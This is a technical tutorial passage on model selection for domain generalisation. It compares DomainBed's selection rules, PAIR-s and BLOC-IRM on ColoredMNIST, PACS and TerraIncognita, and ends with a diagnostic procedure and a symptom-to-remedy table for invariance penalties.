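Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete, because every rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. DomainBed compares three rules, each applied to 20 random settings per algorithm:

- Training-environment validation pools a held-out 20% of each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy there. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
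- Leave-one-environment-out trains one model per training environment, each time omitting that environment and scoring the model on it. The settings with the best average score are then used to retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that all the environments come from a common population.
- The oracle rule scores each setting once on held-out data from the test environment, using only the final checkpoint.

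On ColoredMNIST, averaged over the three choices of test environment, the first version of the paper reports:

| Selection rule | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | Range over nine algorithms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 to 52.0 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 29.0 to 42.6 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.6 to 70.2 |

That version did not include V-REx, but any method scores about 52% if its selected model predicts from colour on the reversed test. When Chen and colleagues ran the same protocol for their PAIR experiments, Fishr averaged 51.8%.

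Their results for each environment show how much the selection rule matters. On the reversed environment, IRMv1 scored 9.9% with training-environment validation and 59.4 ± 5.3% with oracle selection. The search had therefore found networks that relied much less on colour, but they had lower validation accuracy than the others.

Within a single run, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy can also select a model trained without the penalty. In the Fishr search, the penalty could start at any point in the 5,000 training steps. Every checkpoint before that point is an ordinary ERM model, which usually has higher validation accuracy than the later checkpoints. Comparing only checkpoints from after the penalty starts avoids this problem.

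On ColoredMNIST, leave-one-environment-out trains each trial model on a single environment, because one of the three environments is reserved for testing and another is left out. The variance of a single risk is always zero, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero at the ERM solution, so neither penalty distinguishes the spurious feature from the invariant one. For these methods, leave-one-environment-out needs at least three training environments besides the test environment.

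### Scoring risk and penalty together

PAIR-s, the selection rule that Chen and colleagues proposed alongside PAIR-o, treats low penalties as evidence of good OOD performance. Each model's score is a weighted sum of its risk and penalties, with the user's preferences as weights:

1. In each run, discard the early checkpoints and keep the one with the best score.
2. Find the highest and lowest validation accuracy among the checkpoints kept from all the runs, and discard every run below the midpoint.
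3. Of the remaining runs, choose the one with the best score.

The published pseudocode keeps the highest score. Since the score is a sum of losses, a reimplementation should keep the lowest.

The midpoint in step 2 makes the result depend on the worst run. In the two-bit problem, if one run has collapsed to 50% accuracy and the best one reaches 85% by following colour, the midpoint is 67.5% and the digit predictor passes. If no run has collapsed and accuracies range from 75% to 85%, the midpoint is 80%, and the rule discards the digit predictor before comparing scores.

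The table compares PAIR-s with training-environment validation alone. TerraIncognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations as its environments.

| Dataset | Method | Worst environment, validation alone (%) | Worst environment, PAIR-s (%) | Average, validation alone (%) | Average, PAIR-s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | IRMv1 | 9.9 | 24.2 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| ColoredMNIST | Fishr | 9.9 | 22.6 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
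| PACS | IRMv1 | 73.1 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| PACS | Fishr | 79.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| TerraIncognita | IRMv1 | 35.6 | 37.0 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| TerraIncognita | Fishr | 40.4 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 47.7 |

IRMv1's 14.3-point gain on ColoredMNIST is large, but its accuracy of 24.2% is still far below chance, so the selected networks still relied mainly on colour. On TerraIncognita, IRMv1's accuracy in its worst environment rose slightly, while its average fell by almost four points. In their main results, Chen and colleagues report gains across four methods of 0.6 to 2.2 points on PACS and 0 to 3.1 on TerraIncognita, but the PACS figures use validation data from the test environment. Without that data, IRMv1 gained 7.3 points on PACS.

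Some of the improvement may come from the choice of checkpoints in step 1 rather than from the score. On ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues considered only the last five logged checkpoints, which excludes most models from before the penalty switched on. The results compared in the tables differ in both the checkpoints considered and the score used, so they do not separate the two effects.

The losses in the score also come from one small batch of training data per checkpoint. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the score noisy and suggest spending extra time on evaluation. Using held-out data would also guard against penalty overfitting.

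*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes selecting the model that minimises the validation loss together with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much the feature distribution differs between environments. In tests with 12 algorithms, this rule consistently chose better models on ColoredMNIST than validation accuracy did. In the two-bit problem, however, half the images in every environment are red, so a featurizer that keeps only colour has the same feature distribution everywhere. Its MMD is therefore zero, and if the rule avoids colour, the MMD term cannot be the reason.

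### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Most ColoredMNIST experiments compute each gradient from all 50,000 training images. In their 2023 study of IRM training and evaluation, Zhang and colleagues compared this with batches of 1,024. They tested each model in 19 environments, in which colour contradicted the label in 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of images. They report the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments:

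| Method | Average, full batch (%) | Gap, full batch (points) | Average, small batch (%) | Gap, small batch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 3.4 | 68.3 | 2.0 |
| IRMv0 | 65.4 | 4.7 | 68.4 | 1.3 |
| IRM-Game | 65.7 | 8.8 | 67.7 | 1.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 3.8 | 68.4 | 1.7 |

IRMv0 trains a full classifier instead of fixing it at 1.0, and IRM-Game trains one classifier per environment and averages them. Small batches raised the mean accuracy of the study's seven methods from 67.0% to 68.4%, while the best of three techniques designed for large batches reached only 67.6%. Small batches also removed most of the differences between methods, so a ranking from full-batch training may mainly reflect how well each method handles full batches.

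Small batches make the penalty estimate noisier, which matters when λ is large. With 512 images per environment, sampling noise gives the digit predictor an average IRMv1 penalty of about 0.00044. At λ = 10,000 this adds 4.4 to the loss, and the easiest way to reduce it is to shrink the outputs towards zero. The unbiased estimate from two half-batches avoids this bias.

Results from the 19 environments also showed that the standard test can be misleading. IRM-Game scored highest, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1, when colour contradicted the label in 90% of images, but the order reversed when colour contradicted the label in fewer than 40%.

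Each environment mixes images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour contradicts it, so a model's expected accuracy changes linearly with the proportion of each. Given its average and gap, IRM-Game's accuracy must rise from about 61% when colour contradicts the label in 5% of images to about 70% when it does so in 95%. The model was therefore using colour in reverse, which raises its accuracy on the standard test.

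Because the relationship is linear, accuracy on the two groups of images gives the same information as accuracy in all 19 environments. Judging a model takes both the average of the two accuracies and the gap between them. ERM averaged 49.2%, which looks like chance, but its gap was 90.7 points. A constant predictor has a gap of zero even though it ignores the image.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed BLOC-IRM, which turns IRM-Game's separate classifiers into a single one:

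1. Update a separate classifier for each environment by one gradient step on that environment's risk.
2. Average these classifiers.
3. Update the featurizer to reduce the risk of the averaged classifier plus λ times its squared gradient in each environment.

The last step needs a penalty because an average of classifiers is usually not optimal in any one environment. In the study's experiments with a ResNet-18, BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on all five datasets below.

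| Dataset | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | BLOC-IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredObject | 41.1 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| CelebA (smiling faces, with hair colour as the spurious feature) | 72.4 | 72.5 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 70.3 |

### Where penalties stand against ERM

BLOC-IRM beats ERM by more than 20 points on the two datasets with an artificial spurious feature, but by one point or less on the other three. These small gains are over a fairly weak baseline. ERM scores 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. The protocols differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a gain of 0.3 points at 70% accuracy is weak evidence of how much a penalty would add to a stronger model.

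Better selection alone would not have closed this gap for IRMv1. Under the oracle rule, IRMv1 averaged 69.2% over DomainBed's seven datasets and ERM averaged 68.9%, but this lead is entirely due to ColoredMNIST. On the other six datasets, IRMv1 averaged about 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Fishr did better in later experiments by Chen and colleagues, where it averaged about one point more than ERM over ColoredMNIST, PACS and TerraIncognita when models were selected without test data.

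In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis wrote that IRM variants often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM, but the evidence they cite is DomainBed's results from 2020. Their own v-IRMv1 penalty brought no clear gain over ERM on natural images. These results give no reason to expect a tuned penalty to beat tuned ERM on natural images, so ERM is the baseline a new project has to beat.

### A procedure for a new project

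The first step is to reserve one environment solely for the final score and hold out about 20% of the examples in every other environment from training. With three or more training environments, leave-one-environment-out validation is the best available way to choose settings, because each trial still has at least two environments to compare.

Before trying any penalty, run these baselines:

- the best constant predictor, whose loss identifies a collapsed run
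- ERM, with as many search trials as the penalised methods will get
- ERM on a frozen representation, training only the last layer
- a network trained without the spurious feature, if someone knows what it is and can remove it, which gives a realistic ceiling

The following quantities are worth logging at every checkpoint, from the ERM phase onwards:

| Quantity | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Risk and accuracy in each environment, on training and held-out data | A widening difference between training and held-out accuracy signals memorisation |
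| Each penalty on training and held-out data, with the logits rescaled for IRMv1 | A low value on training data means little unless the held-out value is also low |
| Spread of the logits | Almost no spread suggests a constant predictor |
| Cosine of the angle between the gradients of risk and penalty, with the length of each | A value near −1 means that almost any step that lowers one raises the other |
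| Probe accuracy for the invariant feature | A value no higher than an untrained network's means that the penalty has little to select |

The angle between the risk and penalty gradients can be misleading after a long ERM phase, because the risk gradient is then close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. Comparing the risk gradients from two separate batches tests for this. If their directions hardly agree, the batch size is too small for the angle to be meaningful.

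*Fishr* describes a successful run on ColoredMNIST. After the penalty rises at step 190, the risks in the two training environments move closer together, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises sharply. The final network scores 71.2% on reversed colours and 70.2% on grey images. If one environment has noisier labels, even a good model's risks will differ between environments, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* warns that V-REx cannot distinguish such noise from underfitting.

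Tuning everything at once makes failures hard to interpret. A safer order is:

1. Tune the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation with ERM.
2. Choose the length of the ERM phase from the probe and the gap between training and held-out accuracy.
3. Freeze the featurizer and train the last layer with the penalty, raising λ in factors of ten from the starting value $\lambda_0$.
4. Train the whole network only if the frozen version falls short of the ceiling, and reset the optimiser when λ rises.
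5. Try smaller batches, with the unbiased penalty estimate.
6. Turn to Bayesian, sparse or multi-objective methods only for a problem that the logs have identified.

With only two training environments, the user has to select by penalty. One option is to discard runs whose held-out risk is close to the constant predictor's, then keep those whose held-out IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both within sampling noise of zero. The user then picks the remaining run with the lowest held-out risk. In the two-bit problem, this selects the digit predictor regardless of the other runs. No benchmark results support the rule, and it cannot reject a spurious feature that is equally reliable in both environments.

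The number of seeds depends on the spread between runs. If each method has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over seeds, a difference of $d$ between two averages equals two standard errors when the number of seeds per method is

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

When the standard deviation is 1 point, as is common on ColoredMNIST, detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 seeds. ERM on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points in the PAIR experiments, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 36. The ten seeds that the WILDS guidelines recommend for that dataset are enough to detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

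Repeating the chosen settings with new seeds does not measure how much luck in the search for those settings affected the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time. A user who cannot repeat the whole study should at least give every method the same number of trials.

### From symptom to remedy

Check for collapse first, because a constant predictor also has low penalties and can hide the other problems.

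| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse: the loss stays at the constant predictor's value and the logits barely vary | A large λ traps the outputs near zero | Fit one multiplier to the logits without the penalty; a clear drop in loss means the penalty was suppressing a useful feature | Lengthen the ERM phase and reset the optimiser at the switch |
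| Early or late switching: accuracy in a left-out environment changes sharply with the length of the ERM phase | λ rises before the network has learned the invariant feature, or after it has begun to memorise | At the switch, a weak probe score means too early; a wide gap between training and held-out accuracy means too late | Raise λ when that gap starts to widen; if the probe is still weak then, pretrain for more features |
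| Drift to a spurious feature: accuracy in a left-out environment peaks after the switch, then falls | The network lowers its risk by returning to the spurious feature | Log risk and penalty separately, and change the spurious feature in some inputs to see whether predictions change | Freeze the featurizer and train only the last layer |
| Penalty overfitting: the penalty is near zero on training data but clearly positive on held-out data after rescaling | The network has memorised enough examples to satisfy the penalty | Train a narrower network, or use more data, and see whether the two penalties move closer | Freeze the featurizer; if the whole network must train, try BIRM or Sparse IRM |
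| Unreachable trade-off: no λ gives both low penalties and a useful risk, or a larger λ increases reliance on the spurious feature | The penalty favours a spurious solution, or fixed weights handle the conflict with the risk badly | Compute the V-REx penalty of a model whose IRMv1 penalty is near zero; a clearly positive value suggests a spurious solution if label noise is similar across environments | Add the V-REx penalty, then try PAIR-o if fixed weights still fail |
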